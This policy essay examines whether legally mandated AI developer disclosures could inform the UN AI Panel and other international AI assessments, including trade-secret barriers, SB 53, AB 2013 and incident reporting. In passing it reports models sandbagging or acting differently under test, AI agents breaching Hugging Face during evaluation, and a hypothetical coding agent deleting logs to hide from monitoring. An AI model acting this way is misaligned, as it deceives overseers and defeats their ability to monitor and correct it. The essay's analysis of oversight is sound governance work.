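# Mandatory AI developer disclosures as evidence for international AI assessments

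## What international AI assessments need and what transparency laws collect

Since 2023, governments have set up expert bodies to inform many countries about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do and what risks it carries. Over roughly the same period, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, and regulators in China, have required AI developers to publish safety documents, keep technical files and report incidents. The two efforts have had little contact. The expert bodies rely mostly on published research and what companies volunteer. Developers publish the legally required documents, send them to a state or national authority, or keep them in their own archives. Whether the expert bodies could also use these documents depends on who may lawfully share them with whom, and on how complete and truthful they are.

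Here, an international assessment means a report on AI capabilities and risks written for many governments. An assessor is a person or body that prepares one. Assessors do not enforce laws or audit companies for compliance. A mandated record is any document or report that a law requires an AI developer to publish, file or keep available.

### The assessors

The newest assessor is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN Panel). The UN General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. The Secretary-General ran an open call, which drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries, according to the United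 Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The Secretary-General then recommended a list, and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

The Panel must give the General Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add thematic briefs when it sees a need. It released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and announced that day that its first comprehensive report would follow in 2027 (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

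The resolution has few provisions on evidence. The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", it may consult outside experts informally, and it must keep to the non-military domain. The resolution does not oblige any state or company to give the Panel anything. The term "existing research" is open to interpretation, and the Panel has so far read it broadly, citing the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind alongside journal articles in its preliminary report. Documents that developers publish because a law requires it would easily fit that practice. It is less clear whether unpublished filings held by a regulator would count as existing research, and the resolution does not settle the question.

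The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio chairs this one too. About 100 experts contribute, and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominate members of its advisory panel. The report summarizes existing research on general-purpose AI and its risks, and makes no policy recommendations. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have commented on drafts, but a reviewer can correct a sentence without sharing the data behind the correction. As a modest precaution about provenance, the 2025 edition's reference list has an asterisk beside work that AI companies published or that mostly company-affiliated authors wrote.

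The international network of government AI institutes began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Each government staffs its own institute; Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best known. The institutes test models themselves, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with developers, so they can see things that neither the UN Panel nor the writers of the Safety Report can. They also compare methods and run joint tests. They do not produce a regular assessment for all governments, so the network is more a supplier of evidence to assessors than an assessor itself. Most countries have no such institute, and the UN Panel groups the network with other forums that it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc".

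### The UN Panel on its own evidence

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states that the companies under evaluation design most of the evaluation methods. It acknowledges "some legally mandated disclosures", but adds that "government experts primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Unlike medicines and aircraft, AI models do not go through standardized testing by independent parties, so assurance of safety, in the Panel's words, "largely depends on developer goodwill". The passage does not identify the mandated disclosures. Elsewhere the Panel mentions one of them, the duty on providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU to report serious incidents, as a future requirement.

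The Panel also gives reasons why more outside testing would not completely close the gap. A model may have been trained on the answers to a public test. It may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. Some methods for detecting dishonesty require access to the model's internal activations, which outsiders rarely get. Some of the information an assessor wants therefore exists only inside the company: what went into training, what the internal tests found, and what the model did when staff used it before release.

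The Panel ends with a list of seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- economy-wide productivity
- labor markets
- misuse of chemical and biological technology by non-state actors
- energy use and other environmental burdens
- the AI supply chain
- the effectiveness of governance instruments
- effects on individuals and societies

Mandated records would help with only some of these. Developers' safety documents cover biological and chemical misuse, and EU technical files contain figures on energy consumption. Filings under the new laws are also the most direct evidence possible on whether governance instruments work, a subject where the Panel calls the evidence "thin". The same laws collect almost nothing on jobs, wages or social cohesion, so even an assessor with access to every record regulators hold would need other sources on those topics.

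The concentration of AI developers in a few countries makes the task a little easier. By the Panel's figures, private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13. The laws of a few jurisdictions therefore reach most of the developers that matter for an assessment of the most capable systems. But an assessor serving nearly 200 countries would depend on the cooperation of two or three governments.

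Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel's capability claims "rest heavily on developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence". Their two examples are benchmark scores and the estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can finish doubles every few months. They write that the Panel, which itself treats developers' self-assessment as a structural weakness, has to explain how it corrects for that weakness.

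The complaint is methodologically fair, though better examples were available. The Panel adapted its benchmark chart from data by Epoch AI, a research group, and took the doubling estimate from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Neither builds frontier models. "Developer-adjacent" is accurate insofar as evaluators need developers' cooperation to test unreleased systems, but once a model is on sale, anyone who can pay to run it can repeat a public benchmark. The criticism applies more strongly to the Panel's report that leading developers hold back models above certain risk thresholds, which cites only the companies' own policies and announcements. There was not much else to cite. Outsiders can't rerun a company's internal decisions, so records required by law could add evidence about them.

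### Three kinds of mandated record

The transparency laws differ considerably in wording and reach. Assessors can most usefully sort the records these laws produce by where each one ends up.

| Kind of record | Where it is | Example | What an assessor needs in order to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published document | On the developer's website | Frontier AI framework (California) | Nobody's permission |
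| Confidential filing | With a regulator or other public authority | Internal-use summary (California) | The authority's consent, and a law that allows it to consent |
| Retained file | With the developer | Technical documentation of a general-purpose AI model (EU) | A request by the regulator, followed by its lawful consent to share; or the developer's own consent |

Two of the examples come from SB 53, California's law on the most capable AI models. It applies to frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on "large" ones, whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must also send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of how it assesses catastrophic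 risk from using its own models internally.

The third example comes from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to draw up technical documentation and keep it current. No public authority has a copy until the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, requests one.

An assessor can at least ask Cal OES about an internal-use summary, because the office knows that it has one. But possibly no one in government has read a retained file, and a supervisor decides when to request it based on its own enforcement needs, which may not match a scientific panel's schedule. A developer can also be more candid in a confidential filing than in a published document, which it knows customers, investors and rivals will read. Still, it knows that the reader of a filing may have power to investigate or fine it. Technical documentation is the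 closest of the three to working papers, and probably the hardest for an outsider to interpret without help from the engineers who wrote it.

Information about one event can be spread across several documents. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test environment. The developer may file an incident report with a state office, revise the framework on its website, and add a page to a technical file that no regulator has requested. An assessor who reads only the website would see the revision but might never learn the reason for it.

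### What keeps a record confidential

Four legal ideas recur in these regimes. People often group them together as "confidential", although they protect different interests and bind different people.

In both American and EU law, a company's trade secrets are, roughly, information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that the company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A training method can qualify, as can the details of an internal safety test if rivals could learn from them. Publishing a trade secret permanently ends its protection, but sharing it with someone who has a duty of confidence normally does not, so a company that agrees to share one has good reason to check how the recipient stores it.

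Many jurisdictions have laws that let anyone request documents held by a public authority. A public-records exemption means that the authority does not have to release certain documents in response to these requests. Another rule has to determine whether the authority may choose to send those documents to a scientific body, because the exemption by itself covers only public requests.

Professional secrecy forbids officials, and often the outside experts who assist them, from revealing what they learn in their work, usually even after they leave the job. EU law relies heavily on this duty, and Article 78 of the AI Act applies it to those who enforce the Act. Officials bound by it cannot decide on their own to share such information with an international assessment, even if they support the assessment.

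Onward transfer occurs when the authority that received a confidential record passes it to another body. A developer that files a report with one office has accepted only that office as a reader. Laws therefore tend to name who else may receive the record, as SB 53 does for Cal OES, or to attach conditions to any transfer.

Suppose a state office holds a confidential incident report and refuses a journalist's request for a copy under a public-records exemption. If a member of the UN Panel asks for the same report, the exemption does not decide the matter, because the office might be willing to share it. Its lawyers must then look for a provision that permits onward transfer to an international body and check whether secrecy duties forbid it. If they find a way, the developer may still object that the report contains trade secrets that the Panel has no means of protecting. Even if the Panel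 member receives the report, she might not be allowed to quote it.

### The receiving side

A regulator that wanted to send such a record to the UN Panel would need to know who accepts it, where it is kept and whether it could be cited. There is no known published procedure on any of these points. The General Assembly's resolution has no clause on confidential material. The UN's FAQ covers appointments, conflicts of interest and the secretariat, but not private evidence. The Panel's account of how it wrote the preliminary report mentions a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings, but no arrangement for sealed submissions. The International AI Safety Report also has no known public procedure for accepting, storing or citing confidential records.

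In the Panel's case, the gap goes back to the negotiations. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution. The AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own rules of procedure, whereas the UN's climate panel has a plenary of member states that decides them.

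In an earlier proposal, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) recommended an expert committee without ties to companies or governments, and a separate industry advisory council that would meet at least three times a year. They thought companies might share more if the process ran at set intervals. The General Assembly adopted neither recommendation. It left the Panel free to consult outsiders informally, and it asked candidates to disclose conflicts of interest but did not bar people who work in industry. Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. A developer deciding whether to give the Panel a trade secret would have to consider that a competitor's employee might read it.

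Some general UN rules do apply to panel members. They are experts on mission, outsiders who carry out a task for the UN without joining its staff, and they must follow the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002). Experts may not pass on non-public information they learned through their position, even after they leave it. They also may not use it for their own or anyone else's gain, and they must step aside from matters in which they have a financial interest.

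On paper this resembles professional secrecy, but it has two weaknesses for developers. The first is that it exempts disclosures "appropriate in the normal course of their duties", and a Panel member's normal duty is to write public reports. Any other disclosure needs permission from whoever appointed the expert, which for this Panel seems to mean the General Assembly, and seeking its approval for small details would be impractical. The second is enforcement. UN experts have certain legal immunities, and only the Secretary-General can decide whether these exist in a given case and whether to waive them. The national penalties a company relies on to deter leaks therefore might not apply to an expert who leaks its files.

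The United Nations' *Information sensitivity, classification and handling* (2007), a bulletin for the UN Secretariat, is the closest thing to a rule on storing confidential material. It covers documents that outsiders supply in confidence, and commercial information whose release would harm someone's financial interests. A document that arrives with a confidentiality marking keeps it or gets an equivalent one. Departments must lock up such documents and keep a register of the staff who may handle them. "Confidential" papers in the UN archives lose that status automatically after 20 years, while officials review the status of "strictly confidential" papers at that point.

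If the bulletin is still in force, it would give the Panel's secretariat, coordinated by the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, a workable way to keep a record safe. It suits the Panel itself poorly. The register lists staff members, and Panel members are not staff. The preliminary report lists them under 37 countries, with two members each for the United States and China and one for Russia, and they meet mostly online. An authority holding a report on an unpatched security weakness would have to accept all of them as readers or negotiate access for a few, and no rule provides for a subgroup with special clearance.

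### Evidence that readers cannot inspect

Even if the Panel solved all of these problems and obtained many confidential incident reports, readers could not check the claims based on them. This is a problem for public science more than for law. A skeptical reader in any country can look up most of the preliminary report's 386 numbered references. With a confidential filing, the reader has to trust that the developer wrote it honestly and that the Panel read it correctly. Third parties who could correct an error cannot object, because they do not know what the filing contains.

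Confidential evidence is a particular concern for the UN Panel because part of its purpose, according to the UN, is to level the information playing field among member states, most of which cannot examine a frontier model themselves. If its conclusions rested on documents that American or European officials had read and others had not, the Panel would reproduce the imbalance it is meant to reduce. In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues, who are critics of the Panel, asked it to publish its method, records of its deliberations and the evidence submitted to it. Accepting a confidential submission would conflict with the last request unless the Panel published a redacted version or at least a notice that the submission exists.

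The first thematic brief from the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concerns a breach of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. In the accompanying release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel accepts that someone neglected basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that agents trained by today's methods may form aims of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reply in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel has treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and they also object to the Panel's own "structural opacity." The two sides disagree about what caused the breach, and logs and internal reports might do much to settle the question if both could read them. If only the Panel could, its critics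 would have little reason to change their minds.

Confidential evidence can still be useful to an assessor. If the Panel refused it altogether, it would have only what developers volunteer, and that selection has its own bias. Regulators in banking, nuclear power and drug safety have long pooled confidential data across borders. An assessor can also use a confidential record to decide which question to ask, then look for public evidence to cite. Or the authority that holds the records can publish aggregate figures or summaries that combine several reports, so that readers can't identify any single company or event. But there are so few frontier developers that combining reports enough to hide identities may remove most of the useful detail.

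## Documents that developers must publish

Of the records that the law requires, assessors can today use only those that developers publish on their own websites. In California and the EU, these records are of two kinds. Safety documents describe how a developer tests its most capable models and what it does about the results. Training-data statements describe the material a model learned from.

The UN Panel already cites companies' safety policies, but this is weak evidence that the new laws have helped, because large developers published such policies voluntarily before any law required them. The 2026 International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, which left little time to use anything developers published under the law.

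### Safety frameworks and deployment reports

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, lists ten subjects for a frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must describe how it approaches:

- using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
- applying mitigations in response to those assessments
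- reviewing both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
- securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing all of this internally
- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight

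California does not prescribe a threshold, test or acceptable level of risk. A developer complies by describing its own, so two complete frameworks can use scales that do not match. The developer must review its framework at least once a year and must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material modification.

The second document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give its website, a means of contact, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps it took under its framework. Developers may put this information in a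 system card, the longer document that many companies publish with a new model.

SB 53 defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party, but sharing it mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its own staff use, however capable the model is.

A developer may redact either document when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The section does not require an official to approve redactions in advance, nor does it give anyone outside the company a right to read the unredacted text. Still, an assessor who learns from the description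 that a developer removed the details of a biological test for public-safety reasons knows that the details exist and how long the company must keep them, and can ask for them specifically.

In the EU, the equivalent documents come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a full safety and security framework and a report on each covered model. They promise to publish summarized versions where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, a condition that gives them some room to publish nothing. The published versions may leave out whatever would weaken the signatories' safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but readers at least know that a regulator has a fuller text. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), the Code requires signatories to assess the framework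 at least every twelve months, attach a changelog explaining how and why it changed, and send the AI Office each update within five business days.

### OpenAI's framework and the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) released it on 28 May 2026 alongside the older Preparedness Framework, a company policy that can go further than the law and may define catastrophic risk differently.

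The framework covers cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each area except manipulation, it defines three tiers of capability, and an assessor can quote these definitions directly. For example, a Tier 2 cyber model can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, while a Tier 3 cyber model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. In biology and chemistry, a Tier 2 model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to 2021 tools would provide.

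The deployment report then places a particular model on the scale. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a system card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity: given suitable tools and access, it can find new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, without a human directing every stage. This is important evidence on a capability that every international assessment covers. Companies have little reason to exaggerate a danger that brings extra scrutiny, but in this industry claiming a dangerous capability also advertises the model. "Critical" is a term from the Preparedness Framework, but the description closely resembles Tier 3 of the newer document, so readers need both policies to interpret the result.

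| Question | What OpenAI's documents provide | What SB 53 allows it to leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities are dangerous? | Tiers for cyber, weapons and loss of control | Tiers for manipulation; firm tiers for most loss-of-control risks |
| How does the company test for them? | Types of test, expert red-teaming, some third-party evaluation | Full protocols and numerical pass marks |
| What did the tests show? | Conclusions, such as Astra's "Critical" rating | Raw results and transcripts |
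| What has gone wrong? | A procedure for handling incidents | Accounts of individual incidents |
| What do internal models do? | A commitment to assess some risks of internal use | Any deployment report before release |

The gap on test methods exists partly because developers rely on judgment that no document could fully convey. OpenAI says its automated evaluations measure proxies for a dangerous capability. Some can show that a model has not reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. Staff then consider red-teaming, expert opinion and the quality of the tests before reaching "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The company treats the result of a single capability test as a lower bound, since better tools may later draw more out of the same model. This process is reasonable, but an outsider cannot repeat it. OpenAI also documents why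 it accepts the remaining risk and under what conditions its reasoning might fail. An assessor would learn more from that justification than from more test scores, but SB 53 requires the company to publish only summaries.

Astra's timeline shows how SB 53 treats internal models. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that, after several days of internal evaluations, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI published this notice voluntarily, nearly four weeks before the model's release. SB 53 required no transparency report during those weeks, and it would never have required one if OpenAI had kept the model in-house permanently.

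The system card also changed after publication. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) recorded that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix. A week later it added another appendix, on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An assessor citing the card should give the version's date as well as the title.

Comparing different companies' documents is harder than reading one company's, because the same label can mean different things. Anthropic also publishes a separate legal document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, with its own tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a Tier 2 for loss of control, but Anthropic's concerns automated research and development, while OpenAI's describes a model that has the impact of a human expert and can reliably evade detection. An assessor who put the two in the same column of a table would mislead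 readers.

### How complete the frameworks are, and how they change

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks shortly before SB 53 took effect. Scores for commitments to share evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, for promising to inform the public, government bodies, staff and its board in different levels of detail. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%, and Google DeepMind scored 43% for "aiming" to tell authorities about certain dangerous models. All 12 scored zero on letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. SB 53 requires a large developer to state how far third parties took part in its assessments, but an assessor cannot learn from that statement whether the third parties could report what they found.

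These scores are for promises, which developers sometimes change. Zhu tested whether someone who read only a developer's own account of a revision would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction. The study traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers, and labeled a change material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or consequence.

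Eight of the revisions came with such an account, and these eight contained 392 material changes. The accounts failed to identify 252 of them, or 64%. For 134 of those, the developer mentioned the general subject but not the specific change or its direction. The developer did not mention the other 118 even in general terms. Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

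Some of the examples concern matters relevant to an international assessment. OpenAI replaced a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of 2020–2024 rates as its example. It changed this to acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic usually publishes a redline, a copy with every edit marked, but did not do so for its largest revision. Zhu found that the announcement of that revision left 58 of 86 material changes unidentified.

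The headline share fell to 49% when Zhu counted changed sections instead of single commitments. No other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first pass and the later checks, and their results often differed on whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change. The finding that developers say less about changes that weaken their commitments held up in those checks, but it rests on a small number of revisions.

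It is too early to conclude that SB 53's justification rule has failed. The unidentified share was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. Most of the texts were also the companies' older voluntary policies, which are not always the documents they use to comply. xAI's June 2026 revision is a more direct case. Zhu found 44 material changes and no published account of any kind, although California already required a justification for a material modification. This still does not prove a breach, because the statute does not define "material modification" and applies the term to the framework as a whole.

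Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change and its direction. Until it does, assessors can compare the versions themselves if they still have them. SB 53's publication rules do not require a developer to keep old frameworks online. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog describing four versions, but the company had withdrawn the first three from its portal when Zhu looked, so readers could not check the entries against the texts. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework without changing the version number, and the new text no longer covered models that match the frontier without exceeding it. An international body would avoid much of this trouble, with little effort, by saving a dated copy of each framework.

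*Silent Updates* (2026), which scores what model providers disclose after deployment, states that a low score means only that the public record lacks verifiable information. Missing disclosure does not by itself show that a company did something wrong or meant to deceive.

### Summaries of training data

Voluntary disclosure has been weakest on training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) grades AI companies on what they reveal. Companies that prepared no report for the index satisfied 25% of its "upstream" indicators, which cover what goes into building a model, compared with 57% of the indicators on the model itself and 51% of those on what happens after release. A legal duty to publish could therefore add the most information about training data.

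Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content on a template from the AI Office. The template, which runs to six pages, has three parts:

- the provider, the model and the broad types of data
- the sources, separated into public datasets, private datasets, scraped websites, user data, synthetic data and other data
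- the handling of limits on text and data mining, and the removal of illegal content

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the AI Office's explanatory notice, a provider that continues to train a model on new data should update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. Unlike in California, there is no procedure for redacting passages. Confidentiality instead limits how detailed the answers are, and the Act's preamble calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

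In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for published summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. They found four from smaller projects and a similar document from Microsoft that did not mention the EU AI Act, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. One evaluator graded each of the five documents on whichever of 242 weighted questions applied, and another checked the grades.

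| Model | Publisher | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

The high scores show that a willing provider can fill in the template properly. They are a poor guide to what the largest companies will do, since the four top-scoring projects chose to publish early. The scores also measure how well a provider filled in the form, and outsiders cannot check the answers against the data. The template asks relatively little about licensed material, so Bria, which reports training only on such material, could score well while disclosing less than Apertus. Microsoft answered a question about its use of public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

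California's training-data law, AB 2013, has different contents and a wider reach. It requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system, covering at least twelve topics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
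- the number of data points, which may be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or processing, and the reason for it
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
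- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post the training data summary before they offer Californians a new system or a substantial update, including retraining that materially changes performance. The law applies to systems released since 2022, including free ones, and to developers of any size. It exempts certain systems for security, aviation and national defense, but none of these exemptions protects trade secrets as such. The law sets no penalty, so the state would probably enforce it through its general statute against unfair competition.

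The first statements were brief. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that Google posted one short statement for all its generative AI services, including Ads, Search, YouTube and Gemini. Google acknowledged that its datasets "may include or reference" protected material. OpenAI also grouped the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data, and said it began collecting data around 2018.

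These statements are of limited use in a scientific assessment. To check whether a model trained on the answers to a public benchmark, an assessor needs to know whether a particular file was in the data, but neither law requires developers to list individual works. The AB 2013 summaries can show whether a company reports using personal or synthetic data, but when one statement covers a dozen products, a reader cannot tell which products used which kinds of data.

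### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later renamed SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. Its case tests how much a state can make an AI developer publish. The company argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment; that making it reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property; and that the law is too vague to follow. It asked the federal court to suspend enforcement against it while the case continued, and District Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

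xAI's trade-secret claim against AB 2013 failed at this stage for lack of detail. PPC Land describes the claim as too abstract, since xAI had to show that the information the law would make it publish qualified as a trade secret. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A better-documented claim could still succeed, since courts can receive the details of a secret under seal. On appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that xAI still has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

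The free-speech claim depends largely on how strictly the court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Judge Bernal applied an intermediate test from commercial-speech cases, which requires a substantial interest and a rule no more extensive than necessary. In his view, AB 2013 gives customers information about a product. Someone choosing a model for medical questions might want to know whether it was trained on medical data. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy), but that was not enough to suspend the law.

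He was less receptive to the vagueness claim. He reasoned that the phrase "high-level summary" might be unclear by itself but is followed by a precise list, and that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty throughout its complaint.

The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a fair question because the statute's list is open-ended. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. Developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the district court has paused proceedings until the appeal ends.

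Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free-speech ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling on property or vagueness grounds would probably harm them less. Supporters of the challenged law have asked for a more lenient test than Judge Bernal's. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products without unduly burdening companies.

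SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to the trade-secret argument because it lets developers redact secrets from the documents they publish. Under AB 2013, the obvious way to protect a secret is to write vaguely. Marked redactions are better for an assessor because, unlike vague wording, they show that something is missing. SB 53 may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, however. Judge Bernal's reasoning rests on what customers need to know about a product they might use. This fits a deployment report well, but it fits less easily with the part of a framework about models that the company uses only internally, since no customer can buy them. To defend that part, California might have to persuade a court that public safety alone justifies requiring a company to publish it.

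## Confidential reports held by California's Office of Emergency Services

SB 53 lets a developer publish very little about a model that only its own staff use, but California collects information about such models in confidence. Large frontier developers send Cal OES summaries about internal use, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, even when the model has never been on sale. An assessor has no right to see either record. Access depends on what Cal OES may share and on who else may lawfully disclose the same facts.

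Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the internal-use summaries. Section 22757.13, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the incident reports and governs how Cal OES handles both.

| | Critical safety incident report | Internal-use summary |
|---|---|---|
| Who files it | Any frontier developer; members of the public may also report | Large frontier developers |
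| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
| Required contents | Four items | No list |
| Recipients named in the sharing rule | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | None |
| Public-records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Cal OES's annual report | Anonymized, aggregated information | Not covered |

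### What an incident report contains

The law defines only four categories of critical safety incident, and most of them require actual harm. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be a police force or public safety agency instead of Cal OES. The section does not make clear whether the developer must then also file with Cal OES within 15 days, so Cal OES could lack reports of some of the most serious incidents.

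Cal OES's reporting mechanism must include four items:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

A developer could provide all four in three sentences: "On 3 March, a coding agent that our staff were using deleted log entries to hide its actions from our monitoring system. This qualifies because the model deceived us in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The incident involved internal use." An assessor would learn that the event happened, which is useful, but not which model it was, what permissions the agent had, how staff noticed, whether the model did the same thing again in a rerun, or what the company changed afterward.

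There is a reasonable case for such a short form, because a company may not understand an incident after two weeks and a long questionnaire would give it a reason to wait. The four items are also a minimum, so Cal OES could add questions. But the law does little to make the company supply missing details later. A developer that discovers more "may" file an amended report, and Cal OES must review what it receives, but the section gives the office no express power to demand logs or interview engineers. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. SB 53 is stricter about published documents, requiring developers to keep any text they redact from them for five years. The logs that would explain an incident might no longer exist by the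 time an assessor gets permission to ask about it.

Two other provisions limit what reaches the office. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the 10^26 threshold but does not require it. Cal OES may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard counts as complying with section 22757.13 for as long as it does so. That standard need not require any report to California, so Cal OES could receive fewer incident reports after designating it. Developers would still have to send internal-use summaries, because that duty is in the other section.

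### How many reports the office has received

There is no known public count of either kind of record. The Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which directs developers and the public to a secure portal, gives no totals.

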